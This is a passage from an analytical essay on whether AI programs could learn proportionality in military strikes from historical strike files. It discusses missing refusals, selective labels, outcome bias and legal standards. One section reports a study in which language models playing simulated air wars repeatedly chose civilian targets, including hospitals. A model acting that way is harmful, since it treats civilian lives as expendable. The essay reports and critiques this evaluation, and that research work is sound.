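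Strike records often omit harm to services as well. During the campaign against ISIS, the Pentagon's system required staff to track only deaths and injuries directly caused by munitions or military operations. According to Hathaway and colleagues, it did not track deaths from dirty water after a US strike damaged a treatment plant. A legal disagreement lies behind this omission. The United States and Israel hold that a building with a military use can become a military objective and stop being a civilian object, in which case damage to the building itself isn't weighed as civilian harm. Critics answer that commanders could then ignore what a power station or hospital does for civilians if it serves even a minor military purpose.

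A blank in the file is therefore ambiguous. If the commander didn't consider the water supply, the file is a complete record of what the commander weighed, though the decision may have been wrong. If the commander refused the strike because of the water supply but didn't record that reason, the refusal will mislead the program, as the unrecorded hospital did in the four-strike example.

When strike records include casualty figures, the figures can be badly wrong. For 2019, the Pentagon reported 21 civilian casualties in Syria, while Airwars counted between 490 and 1,118 (Tritten, 2022, *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes*). The two use different standards of proof, but RAND's researchers judged Airwars' procedures very rigorous and the military's flawed by comparison.

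*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) uses the military's own files to document "flawed intelligence, faulty targeting, years of civilian deaths". Its opening case, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for the series, is a July 2016 raid on the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar. US special operations forces bombed what they took to be three ISIS staging areas and reported killing 85 fighters, but they had hit houses. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites a later Times investigation that found basic flaws in how the military dismissed claims of civilian casualties.

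McNerney and colleagues explain why the military misses so many civilian casualties. Crews can rarely establish who was inside a building they have bombed, intelligence staff concentrate on the enemy, and reviewers demanded more proof than the official standard required before they called a report credible. Outside sources alerted the Pentagon to 58 per cent of the civilian casualties it identified from 2015 to 2017. The official count would presumably have been much lower in a war that no outside group was watching.

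Undercounting deaths after a strike does little damage to a program that learns only the weighting, because the commander based the decision on an estimate made beforehand. It does more damage if developers also use the counts to improve the estimates. Suppose the correct value of k is 2 and a proposed strike has an advantage of 8. With five expected deaths, the program refuses the strike, since 8 is less than 2 × 5. If the program has learned from undercounts to predict only one death, it wrongly approves the strike, since 8 is more than 2 × 1.

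Inconsistent terms for certainty also make strike records hard to compare. The Pentagon's plan told the Joint Staff to standardise the terms that intelligence and operations staff use, but the DoD Inspector General concluded that the work did not meet the plan's intent. If "probable" means 60 per cent at one headquarters and 80 per cent at another, a program that pools their files will treat different levels of certainty as the same.

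In *Proportionality under Pressure*, written for an international commission on military AI, Dorsey (2025) argues that better columns would not be enough, because columns can't capture a proportionality judgment at all. The judgment depends on matters such as how immediate a threat is, what the enemy intends and how ambiguous the information is, along with moral and legal reasoning that numbers leave out. Dorsey's main example is the casualty cutoff, because a commander can come to treat any strike below the number as acceptable. Dorsey thinks software that produces its own figures from historical strike data would make this worse, because the figures look like justifications. Dorsey also warns of anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first number one sees even when later information supports a different one.

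Dorsey's claim that deterministic data processing leaves no room for uncertainty or incomplete intelligence goes too far. Statistical models routinely deal in probabilities, and a language model can read both numbers and a paragraph about the enemy's intentions. Anchoring is harder to answer, because it may already have affected the decisions in the files. If commanders relied on the casualty estimate because it was the only number that looked firm, the estimate will predict their verdicts very well. A program would then learn to rely on the estimate too, and its success at predicting the verdicts would look like evidence that this was right.

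### Six hundred decisions

Suppose a headquarters overcomes these problems and assembles 600 complete files in one format. Commanders approved 570 of the strikes and refused 30. The designers want to learn how ten factors affected these decisions: expected deaths, expected injuries, military advantage, type of target, time of day, children nearby, a hospital nearby, damage to water or power, quality of the intelligence, and time pressure.

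How much a statistical model can learn about a yes-or-no decision depends largely on how many cases have the rarer answer. The 600 files contain only 30 refusals, or three for each of the ten factors. An old rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten per factor. Statisticians dispute the exact figure, but by that standard the designers need 100 refusals, which would take 2,000 files at the same rate of refusal.

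Three refusals are too few because chance can easily produce them. Suppose 30 of the 600 proposed strikes were near a hospital. Commanders refused 5 per cent of all strikes, so they would probably refuse one or two of these 30 even if the hospital made no difference. If they refused three, the refusal rate near hospitals would be 10 per cent, twice the average, and a program may give hospitals a lot of weight. But chance alone would produce three or more refusals in 30 strikes about 19 per cent of the time. With ten such features, unrelated to each other and with no effect on refusals, at least one would show this false pattern in almost nine sets of files out of ten.

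The usual test, which measures how often a program agrees with the commanders, would not catch the problem, because a program that approves everything agrees in 95 per cent of the files. If the designers hold back 120 files for testing, only about six will be refusals, so a single lucky guess raises the share of refusals detected by 17 percentage points. The files also can't cover every combination of circumstances. Even if each factor were a yes or no, ten of them would make 1,024 combinations, more than there are files.

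Designers can manage with fewer files if they assume more. A model with a single k needs only a few close calls, as the four-strike example showed, but it can't learn anything about hospitals. Designers could also ask lawyers which factors matter and drop the rest, or fix some of the weights in advance. These steps are sensible, but each replaces something they meant to learn from the records with something they already believed.

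Larger forces have more files, but perhaps not many more useful ones. If one in fifty of the coalition's 35,000 strikes raised a serious question about civilians, the whole campaign produced 700 hard decisions, though that rate is only a guess for illustration. According to the DoD Inspector General, most of the US military's combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, have not carried out strikes recently. They would have even fewer useful records of their own.

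### Substitutes for real files

If real files are scarce, designers could invent strike scenarios and ask experts to judge them. They could state the military advantage in each scenario, include as many hard cases as they need, and change one fact at a time. For example, to learn how much weight experts give to a hospital, designers could show them the same strike with and without one, which is impossible with an archive of past strikes.

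Scenarios are less realistic than actual strike decisions. The experts know that nobody will die, and they read a tidy page instead of hours of conflicting reports. They may also disagree with one another. A scenario contains only the facts its author thought of, so if the author forgets about dialysis machines, even a thousand judgments will not take them into account. Maathuis's 54 cases were complete because their author had likewise decided in advance what could vary.

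The most developed work of this kind concerns medicine. In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, studies battlefield triage, where medics must decide whom to treat first and often have no single right answer. Researchers put difficult scenarios to trusted people and measure the attributes that drive their decisions, then put the same scenarios to an algorithm and compare (DARPA 2022). Different teams measure the attributes, build the algorithms and carry out the evaluation (DARPA 2023). The programme also aims to score how closely an algorithm matches a person, and hopes the score will establish trust. Turek (2024), of DARPA, defines this trust as a person's willingness to delegate a hard decision to the machine.

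Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes one contractor's system that chooses a medical treatment in two steps. A language model, given a few worked examples, rates how strongly each option reflects a given attribute. A simple formula then picks the option whose rating is closest to the target person's score. Suppose a medic scores 0.8 out of 1 for putting members of their own unit first, and the model rates "treat the soldier from our unit" at 0.9 and "treat the stranger" at 0.2. The system chooses the soldier because 0.9 is closer to 0.8. With the same ratings, it would choose the stranger for a medic who scored 0.1. The developers can change the system's values by changing one number, which anyone can read.

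McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured four attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*: how far someone favours patients who were not to blame for the situation, favours their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. The aligned systems matched human targets significantly better than unadjusted ones on all four. In the main test, 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, saw decisions by different systems but did not have to rely on them in a real emergency. When they had to delegate to one system, they chose the aligned one over the unadjusted one 85 per cent of the time. Their trust ratings also rose with alignment, but only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.2.

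This method is encouraging for strike decisions because it doesn't need thousands of files. A short set of well-designed questions can place a person on a scale, and a language model can then apply that scale to new cases. But the researchers had to choose the attributes first. They also measured whether medics would hand over a decision to a system that makes decisions as they do, which doesn't show whether the decision is a good one. Nobody has shown that the method works for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. The programme's second phase extends it to cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026).

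General language models are another possible substitute. They could help by reading the free text in old files and copying facts into columns, though they can't extract what nobody wrote down. A designer might go further and let a model supply the judgments themselves.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how the models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 choose targets. Each model ran 30 simulations of an international crisis fought from the air, playing all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, it chose up to three actions per country from a menu of 30. Half the actions on the menu were strikes, divided equally between military, dual-use and plainly civilian targets. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty value by averaging the casualties from three real attacks in a conflict database. The value was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station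 and 210 for a hospital.

All three models attacked civilian targets. LLaMA did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 times and Gemini 0.90 times, but only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant. LLaMA chose at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its simulations and Gemini in one-sixth. As the crisis went on, the average casualty value of the models' dual-use and civilian strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

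This behaviour is alarming, but it is poor evidence of how models weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Deliberately bombing a refugee camp is an attack on civilians, which is banned whatever the military advantage. Proportionality matters for the bridges and railway stations, but the benchmark doesn't measure the advantage of striking them, so it can't show how much civilian harm a model would accept for a given gain. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu where half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and no human players took the same test. Developers have since replaced all three models, and the newer ones may behave quite differently.

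Still, in identical situations, one model attacked civilian targets almost four times as often as another. This is a reason to be cautious about using language models to fill gaps in strike files, because some of the missing judgments would depend on which model a headquarters chose.

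## Which proposed strikes leave a usable record

The proposal's second premise is that the recorded cases represent the cases to come. Strike files are not a random sample of possible strikes, because past decisions determined which cases, or which outcomes, were recorded. Statisticians call such data selectively labelled. Even 600 complete files in a single format can mislead a program if they don't represent the cases it will face.

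*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses bail decisions to explain the problem. A court learns whether a defendant will turn up for trial only if a judge releases them. Similarly, nobody learns how many civilians a refused strike would have killed. A court at least knows whom it detained, whereas an armed force may have no record that a commander refused a strike, or that anyone proposed it.

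### How strikes drop out of the record

Staff drop many proposals before a commander sees them. The December 2015 edition of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction told analysts to stop if nobody had positively identified the target or confirmed that it was a valid military one. If a place is on the no-strike list, as schools and hospitals are, staff must also decide that it has lost its protection. In November 2014, for example, the coalition fighting ISIS bombed two compounds in Harim, Syria, that it had first classed as civilian homes. According to Hathaway and colleagues, staff had lifted the protection after concluding that foreign extremists mainly used the compounds as a meeting place and safehouse. The US aid agency later reported that the strike had killed two children. An archive of approved strikes would include these compounds, but not the homes that staff left on the list.

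The campaign group Human Rights Watch heard about the same kind of sifting when it investigated the 2003 air war in Iraq. A senior official at US Central Command, which ran the war, said that planners had started with over 11,000 aim points, the spots that individual weapons are meant to hit. "Many were thrown out, many were mitigated," the official said. The command listed 24 to 28 targets with high casualty estimates and briefed them up to President Bush. US forces hit twenty of them. These figures don't give a refusal rate, since one target can have many aim points and the official didn't explain why the other listed targets weren't hit. But the president's files would have held only about two dozen cases, and none of the proposals that planners rejected at lower levels.

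Refusals can also go unrecorded. An approved strike produces paperwork for the orders, the flight and the explosion, while a refusal may be only a few words over the radio. For targets that appear suddenly, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected even the casualty estimate to be "a verbal call" that someone should document for later review. A crew may also abort because enemy defences rule out the attack heading that is safest for civilians, and the archive loses an example of restraint if nobody records the abort as a decision about civilians.

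Finally, only strikes that went ahead can have recorded outcomes, and many of them have none. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the process for assessing bomb damage was "broken" because it could not keep up with the battlefield. The casualty assessments that Khan obtained cover only a small fraction of the strikes against ISIS, because staff opened an assessment only after someone alleged harm.

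The missing outcomes of refused strikes matter if developers use past strikes to improve casualty estimates. In a hypothetical example, staff estimate four deaths for each of 100 proposed strikes. In 60 of them, live video shows an empty street, and a strike would kill one person on average. In the other 40 it shows a crowd, and a strike would kill eight. The average across all 100 is 3.8, so the staff's estimate is about right. The commander watches the video, approves the 60 and refuses the 40. The archive now shows an average of only one death per strike, because the more dangerous strikes were never carried out. If nobody recorded what the video showed, a program will lower the estimate from four to one for every new proposal of this kind, including those with a crowd in the street.

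### A record of approvals

Missing refusals widen the range of weights that fit the record. In the four-strike example, the commander's two approvals and two refusals put k above 1.8 and at most 3. Without the refusals, only strikes 1 and 2 remain, and every k from 0 to 3 fits, including 0, which describes a commander who gives civilian lives no weight and approves everything. A designer who takes the midpoint, 1.5, gets a program that approves strike 4, which the commander refused, because its advantage of 9 exceeds 1.5 × 5.

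Collecting more approvals doesn't help. Each one sets an upper limit on k and none sets a lower limit, so a larger archive can only leave the range of possible values unchanged or lower its upper end towards zero. The toy model from the garage example, which turns A − kC into a probability of approval, does even worse. For strike 2, with an advantage of 6 and two expected deaths, it gives an 88 per cent chance of approval if k is 2 and 99.8 per cent if k is 0. With only approvals to match, training always reduces the error by lowering k, even below zero. When k is −1, the probability is 99.97 per cent, and the program has learned to count civilian deaths as a reason to strike. A designer would notice this and forbid negative values, and the program would then settle on zero.

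Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up to 29 civilians to take out Saddam Hussein* describes a real record of this kind, drawing on a book by the journalist Andrew Cockburn. Michael Moseley, then vice chief of staff of the US Air Force, reported at least fifty requests for clearance to risk thirty or more civilian lives. Nobody had refused any of them, and Cockburn calls the approval "pretty much pro forma".

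Such approvals do put an upper limit on k. On the invented ten-point scale, approving thirty expected deaths for even the most valuable target means that k is at most 0.33. But the approvals don't show whether anyone was weighing the deaths. Staff may have forwarded only requests that they expected to succeed, in which case the senior officials might have refused a worse one. The evidence on this is mixed. Central Command did throw out or alter many planned strikes, but a Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that the command had not done adequate casualty estimates for all its strikes on Iraqi leaders, because it thought there was too little time. It launched fifty of those strikes and killed none of the intended targets. The four that Human Rights Watch researched killed 42 civilians.

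Even if an archive keeps some refusals, a program's overall accuracy can hide how little it has learned from them. Suppose a program catches 24 of the 30 refusals in the 600 files but wrongly rejects 40 of the 570 approved strikes. It is right in 554 cases, or 92 per cent. A system that always approves is right in 95 per cent, but the program would be far more useful as a warning. Designers can show this difference by reporting missed refusals and wrongly rejected strikes separately. If the headquarters has thrown the refusals away, only wrongly rejected strikes can be counted, and the system that always approves scores 100 per cent.

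Now suppose that staff had dropped another 400 proposals before the 600 reached the commander. Of the 1,000 proposals, 570 went ahead, so a system that always approved would match the headquarters' decisions only 57 per cent of the time. Whether this matters depends on where the system will be used. If it advises the commander after the same staff have done the same sifting, the 600 files are a fair sample of the proposals it will handle. If it screens raw targets as they come in, perhaps from software that nominates them, it will also receive the kinds of proposal that staff used to drop, and its training will have included no examples of them.

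### The strike that staff replanned

Some of the most useful evidence about restraint comes from strikes that went ahead. For example, a staff plans to hit a weapons store by day with a large bomb, scoring the military advantage at 7 and estimating six civilian deaths. Someone objects, and the staff replans the strike for night with a smaller weapon. The advantage score falls to 6 and the estimate to one death, and the commander approves.

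If the headquarters stores only the last version, this is an easy approval that no one would look at twice. A program learns that commanders approve strikes with one expected death, and the five people whom the staff took trouble to spare have left no mark on the data. What it could have learned depends on what the archive keeps:

| Archive | What follows for k |
|---|---|
| Approved version only | at most 6 |
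| Both versions, with the day plan marked "replaced by a better plan" | above 0.2, at most 6 |
| Both versions, with the day plan marked "refused, too many deaths" | above about 1.17, at most 6 |

The lower limit in the second row comes from the choice between the plans. Preferring the night attack means 6 − k is greater than 7 − 6k, so k is greater than 1/5. The third row's limit is higher because refusing the attack means 7 is less than 6k, so k is greater than 7/6.

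A discarded plan is not always one the commander refused. The law requires planners to choose feasible methods that reduce civilian harm, even if the original plan would have been lawful. Staff may have dropped the day attack because a better one was available, and the commander might have approved six deaths if it had been the only option. A program that counts every replaced plan as a refusal will overestimate k.

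This kind of replanning was common in Iraq in 2003. US and British forces bombed at night when fewer people were on the streets, used delayed fuzes to contain the blast, and chose attack angles with schools and hospitals in mind. Human Rights Watch concluded that the process mostly worked well for targets planned in advance. But better replanning leaves fewer hard choices in the final files.

Often there would be no earlier estimate to store, because staff usually estimate casualties only after other weapons and methods have failed to spare nearby civilians. An analyst who protects those civilians by changing the fuze may never calculate that the original plan would have killed six. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did require a casualty analysis for every target that also served a civilian purpose. For other targets, someone would have to keep the discarded plan and go back to estimate its harm.

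### Borrowing from the bail courts

Researchers in other fields have worked on selective labels for years. The bail studies, which are the best known, rely on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random and on some judges releasing more people than others.

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses a method called contraction. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to appear. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100, and 14 fail to appear. To test an algorithm, researchers have it rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and "detain" the ten riskiest. If seven of those ten failed to appear, the remaining 80 include 11 failures, three fewer than under the stricter judge. The two groups of defendants are comparable because they were assigned to judges at random. Because the algorithm only detains people whom the lenient judge released,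 researchers know what each of them did and don't have to guess about anyone who stayed in jail.

Kleinberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained an algorithm on released defendants and checked it using differences in judges' leniency. In their simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without raising crime.

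Strike approval doesn't meet the first condition, because proposals don't reach strict and lenient commanders at random. If a casualty cutoff determines who reviews each strike, a colonel might approve 98 per cent of strikes with low estimates while a general approves 80 per cent of those with high ones. The general looks stricter, but both may have the same k. Even without a cutoff, assignment wouldn't be random if harder cases still went to senior officers.

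The duty roster is probably the closest thing to random assignment of cases to officers. When a target appears suddenly, the decision may fall to whichever officer is on shift, and officers who rotate through the same shifts should see similar cases over time. An armed force could search its records for periods when officers rotated this way. It would need many decisions by each officer, and would have to check that nobody held difficult proposals for a commander they preferred.

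Even then, contraction would answer only part of the question, because it would leave out military advantage and count actual deaths instead of the ones the commander expected. In bail, a missed court date is the outcome the algorithm predicts. The equivalent here would be civilian deaths, so researchers could test whether a program that vetoes some of the lenient officer's strikes would leave fewer deaths than the strict officer's choices. A program could do well on this test by vetoing the ten strikes with the most deaths, even if they were also the ten that mattered most to the war.

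Newer work relaxes some of these conditions but still requires assumptions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also uses differences between decision-makers, treating the assignment of cases to them as a natural experiment. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives ranges rather than exact answers for cases where the decision-maker saw something that isn't in the data, such as the live video mentioned above.

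Researchers may only be able to give a range for the average number of people the 100 proposed strikes would have killed. The 60 approved strikes killed one person each on average. If no such strike could kill more than 20 people, the 40 refused strikes would have killed between 0 and 20 each on average, which puts the average for all 100 between 0.6 and 8.6. To get a single figure, researchers would have to assume that approved and refused strikes with the same recorded facts would have killed equally many people, and that every kind of strike had some chance of approval. The video makes the first assumption false. If commanders never approve strikes next to a working hospital, the second is false too, and there are no data on such strikes.

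That last difficulty is also one reason ordinary corrections for biased samples fail. They give extra weight to the kinds of case that are rare in the data, but no weight can make up for a kind that is absent. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard methods often fail here even when the record holds everything the decision-makers saw. Their remedy is to fill in the missing label when many experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, on the assumption that the outcome would have been bad.

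Filling in the label has some promise for strikes because it suits the clearest cases. If every commander who considered bombing a crowded market refused, it seems reasonable to treat the next such proposal as a refusal too. But this requires a record of the refusals, and enough commanders must have judged similar strikes for their agreement to be good evidence. It also assumes that the commanders were right, or at least that they all refused because of the civilians and not because of a standing order to save ammunition.

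D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the basic problem as evaluating a system on data from "the very decision system we seek to improve". The methods D'Amour reviews have been tested in a criminal justice setting, but no comparable test on strike decisions seems to have been published.

### Refused loans and unlabelled targets

Banks have a similar problem, because a lender sees whether a borrower repays but not whether a rejected applicant would have. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* points out that mistakes are therefore visible only when the decision-maker was lenient, which may push people towards harshness. A commander's visible mistakes are likewise the approved strikes that went wrong. Few people will object if this makes commanders more cautious about civilians,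 but it is another way the records reflect what commanders could be blamed for as well as what they valued.

Credit analysts use the term "reject inference" for their attempts to fill this gap. The cheapest method fits a model to accepted borrowers and extends it to rejected applicants with similar incomes and debts. It works only if the loan officer had no reason for the rejection beyond those figures. Lenders can also check how a rejected applicant repaid a loan from another lender, or lend to a small random sample of applicants they would normally reject. The loans to this sample cost money, but they show whether such applicants repay.

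A headquarters can use the first method, but with the same weakness that the live video exposed. The other two mostly don't transfer. Other forces rarely strike a target that a commander has refused, although an ally with different rules has occasionally flown the mission instead. And a military could not lawfully measure civilian deaths by bombing a random sample of the targets that commanders had refused as excessive.

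Another approach is to learn from positive and unlabelled examples, using a set of confirmed positives and a pool of cases that could be either positive or negative. A hospital, for instance, knows which of its patients have a disease, but people who never came in may or may not have it. For strike decisions, the approved strikes would be the positives. The pool would hold every other nominated target, whether staff removed it, the commander refused it, or circumstances changed before a decision.

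The known positives are rarely typical. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives the example of patients, who are more likely to see a doctor if they have money or severe symptoms. Some methods correct for this with a propensity score, the probability that a true positive with given characteristics gets a label. If half of the acceptable strikes near hospitals end in a recorded approval, these methods count each such approval as two. The program has to know or estimate the score, and whether a positive gets a label must depend only on recorded characteristics.

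It would be very hard to estimate what share of the strikes a headquarters finds acceptable end in a recorded approval. Suppose 30 per cent of nominated targets near water plants are recorded as approved. One headquarters might have found all the targets acceptable but dropped 70 per cent because aircraft were busy elsewhere. Another might have found only 30 per cent acceptable and gone ahead with all of those. The first is far more willing to strike near water plants, but both would have the same pool of nominations and the same approvals. Only the reasons why proposals were dropped can distinguish the two cases.

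### Logging the refusals

An armed force could keep this information by logging every proposal, revision and refusal, with the estimates at each stage, the name of the person who decided, and the reason. Most of this work is already done on computers, and the 2015 instruction told analysts to save their assumptions in the electronic target folder. A log would be simpler than the statistical methods above and would require fewer assumptions.

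Keeping a record of refused, revised and dropped proposals would fix much of the problem. If the archive included the refusals, the four strikes would again imply that k is above 1.8. Logging revisions would preserve the choice between six deaths and one. Recording the proposals that staff dropped would show designers how much the commander's cases differ from the raw proposals, so they could decide where the system can safely be used.

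The reasons for refusals are as important as the refusals. Suppose staff drop a strike with an advantage of 8 and one expected death because of cloud over the target. If the log records only "refused", the entry implies that k is above 8, which contradicts the approval of strike 2. Thousands of such entries would lead a program either to rate commanders as wildly inconsistent or to greatly overestimate how much they value civilians. The log therefore needs separate codes for at least a misidentified target, bad weather, a better plan and excessive civilian harm. Some decisions will have several reasons, and a free-text note would help with those.

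Officers may not fill in the log well. A team with four minutes to decide on a moving target will write its reasons afterwards, if at all, and people who know that lawyers may read the log will word their entries with that in mind. Some may prefer to settle an awkward proposal in conversation and never enter it. Rules can help by making a record unavoidable. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that casualty cutoffs, or something like them, were needed as a "forcing mechanism" for discussing what harm was acceptable. Cutoffs also forced staff to send a request to someone else, which is likely to leave a record. An armed force that has dropped cutoffs would need another point at which the log becomes compulsory.

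A headquarters could also send a random sample of proposals to a second commander, who would judge each one without knowing the first commander's answer. The second judgement would be logged but could never authorise a strike. This would give researchers the random assignment that real strike approval lacks, at no risk to civilians. They could then see how commanders differ when given the same file, but still not what a refused strike would have done.

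No log can supply that outcome, and starting one now won't recover refusals from past wars. It might take years to collect enough close cases to be useful. The log would also miss targets that nobody nominated. An intelligence officer who knows that the general never approves strikes near schools will stop proposing them, so the log will contain no refusals that reflect the general's firmest rule.

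## Whether an approval shows that a strike was lawful

The proposal's third premise is that commanders decided correctly. Even a perfect log would record only what they decided, so a program can learn the law from strike records only if an approval is good evidence that the strike was lawful and a refusal is good evidence that it would have been unlawful.

In machine learning, the ground truth is the correct answer against which researchers check labels and predictions. Researchers training a program to find tumours in scans can get it from biopsies. A strike record contains no ground truth, so a designer has to work out what the labels mean and whether anyone could correct the wrong ones.

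### Four meanings of "approved"

The word "approved" shows that a commander said yes. A designer may also take it to mean that the commander believed the strike was lawful, that a reasonable commander could have approved it, or that it was lawful. Some variations on the garage strike show how one of these can be true when another is false.

| What happened | Label | Commander thought it lawful | A reasonable commander could have approved | Lawful |
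|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general reads a careful file and agrees | approved | yes | yes | yes |
| The general rightly thinks the harm excessive, but wants to impress headquarters | approved | no | no | no |
| The general doesn't open an annex reporting a wedding party in the flats | approved | yes | no | no |
| Staff overlook a smaller bomb in stock and tell the general there is none | approved | yes | yes | no |
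| The general finds the harm acceptable, but orders forbid any strike near homes | refused | yes | yes | yes |

The first four files carry the same label, but only one of those strikes was lawful. The general who skipped the annex acted honestly, but the law holds commanders to what they could reasonably have learned. The general who never heard about the smaller bomb weighed the harm properly on the facts in the file. The armed force still broke the law, because its planners had to choose the feasible method that would do the least harm. According to the ICRC, participants at the 2016 expert meeting on proportionality stressed that a party to a conflict can violate the rule even when no individual is criminally responsible.

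Lawyers also disagree about what the law says, so a careful commander with good advice may still be wrong. The experts at the same meeting discussed an attack that would damage the only bridge available for delivering aid to civilians. A few thought a commander who reasonably expected quick repairs could count less harm from the interrupted aid. Most thought repairs were too speculative to count. If a commander approved the attack based on the minority view, the file would look like the file for any other approved strike.

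The test courts use is closest to the third meaning, whether a reasonable commander could have approved the strike. According to *‘Excessive’ ambiguity* (Wright, 2012), the Israeli Supreme Court asked in a case on targeted killings whether the decision was one "that a reasonable military commander was permitted to make". A commander may also turn down a permitted strike, so "approved" and "refused" can both be correct for the same proposed strike. A learning program normally treats these labels as opposites, so if two commanders label nearly identical strikes differently, it counts at least one of the labels as an error to reduce.

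### Refusals that the law did not require

Policy is often stricter than law. In May 2013 the White House issued guidance for strikes on terrorist targets outside areas of active hostilities. It required "near certainty" that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. The ICRC lists this requirement and NATO's zero-casualty policy in Libya as standards that went beyond the law.

If a program treats a refusal under such a policy as a judgment that the harm would be excessive, it will overestimate k, as it would with the strike that staff dropped because of cloud.

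The right label can also change with the type of war. Wright, a US military lawyer who advised a division headquarters in Iraq in 2007 and 2008, describes US Army doctrine for fighting insurgents, which warns that civilian deaths can turn the population against the government and strengthen the insurgency. On Wright's reading, commanders in such a war should hold back even when the expected civilian harm and the military advantage are evenly matched, although the law would let them attack. The same army could therefore refuse a strike in one war and approve an identical one in another without changing its view of the law.

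Unlawful approvals make k look too low, but a designer can't assume they cancel out the effect of refusals based on policy. A strict policy affects every file from a campaign, while nobody knows how common unlawful approvals are without reviewing the approvals.

### Why results cannot correct the labels

The legality of a strike depends on the harm the commander should have expected, so it can't be judged by the harm that resulted. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court followed this principle when they considered the Israeli boarding of a ship bound for Gaza, in which ten civilians died. According to the ICRC's summary of their 2015 filing, Israeli forces had probably expected low-level violence and some casualties, but not ten deaths. The prosecutors did not regard the boarding as disproportionate.

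Labeling strikes by their results can badly mislabel them. Suppose the law did set a limit, at k = 2, and a bomb has a one-in-five chance of going astray and killing twenty people in a market, but otherwise kills nobody. The expected harm is four deaths, so a strike with an advantage of 6 is unlawful, since 6 is less than 2 × 4. But four out of five such strikes would kill nobody, and a designer who labels strikes by their results would mark those as lawful. If the chance of a stray bomb were one in fifty, the expected harm would be 0.4 deaths and the strike would be lawful, but one such strike in fifty would still kill twenty people and be marked unlawful.

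Results from many strikes are more useful than the result of one. If a hundred strikes of the first kind kill about 400 people, staff can tell that their estimate of four deaths per strike was sound, but not whether four deaths were too many for an advantage of 6.

Official investigators could reread the files and correct the labels, but they usually know how the strike turned out. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, tested whether such knowledge affects how laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience judge military decisions. According to Pursuit's *How do you judge tough military decisions?*, the study used three hypothetical cases, one inspired by an air strike on a stolen truck near Kunduz in Afghanistan. Everyone received the same facts about the decision, but some participants learned that civilians had died and others that none had. Knowing the outcome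 affected participants' judgments even though it should make no difference under the law, and expertise reduced this bias somewhat.

Outcome bias would distort judgments of the files that investigators see most. Anyone relabelling the casualty assessments that Khan obtained would already know that someone had alleged civilian harm. A reckless strike that hurt nobody would probably never be reviewed. An armed force could reduce the problem with little effort by giving reviewers the file as it stood before the attack. Reviewers might still recognise a famous strike, and they would still need a standard to judge it by.

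### What the courts have supplied

Courts have rarely applied the proportionality rule to a particular attack, so their rulings do little to supply that standard. Even the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which did more than any other international court to develop the law of war, applied the rule in few cases.

In 2000 a committee reported to the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to put the same relative values on military advantage and civilian harm. Commanders with different doctrine, combat experience or national military histories might also disagree. The committee proposed the reasonable military commander as the standard. It expected such commanders to agree in many clear cases but left room for argument in close ones, which are the cases where commanders mainly need help.

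The committee also reviewed NATO's missile strike on the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade, which killed between ten and seventeen civilians. The committee called the toll high but not "clearly disproportionate" and did not refer the case for prosecution. Wright notes that it never stated how many deaths NATO had expected. The word "clearly" is also a problem because it comes from the criminal test in the statute of the International Criminal Court, while the rule that binds armed forces forbids any excessive harm.

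Suppose the law forbids strikes below k = 2, but a strike is a crime only if it is "clearly excessive", meaning below k = 1. With an advantage of 6, a strike would be unlawful above three expected deaths and criminal only above six. A strike with five expected deaths would therefore be unlawful, but no one could be prosecuted for it. A designer who labeled every unprosecuted strike lawful would mislabel this one.

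The tribunal's judges did find some attacks excessive. In the case of Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general who besieged Sarajevo, they ruled on the shelling of a crowd of about 200 civilians and some off-duty soldiers. They didn't know how many soldiers were there, but held that the expected harm was clearly excessive. In the later trial of Radovan Karadžić, different judges called the same incident indiscriminate fire, according to the ICRC. Indiscriminate fire is also unlawful, but finding it doesn't require weighing soldiers against civilians. The incident is therefore a doubtful example of proportionality, and it was also an easy case.

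The case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina looked more useful. Croatian forces had fired artillery at an apartment where they believed the Serb leader Milan Martić might be. The trial judges thought the chance of hitting Martić very slight, but accepted that the shelling could disrupt his ability to move, communicate and command. They weighed this against the risk to a mostly civilian neighbourhood and found the attack excessive. The appeals judges, with two dissenting, overturned the judgment. On the shelling of the apartment, they objected that the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage or made any findings on the resulting damage and casualties.

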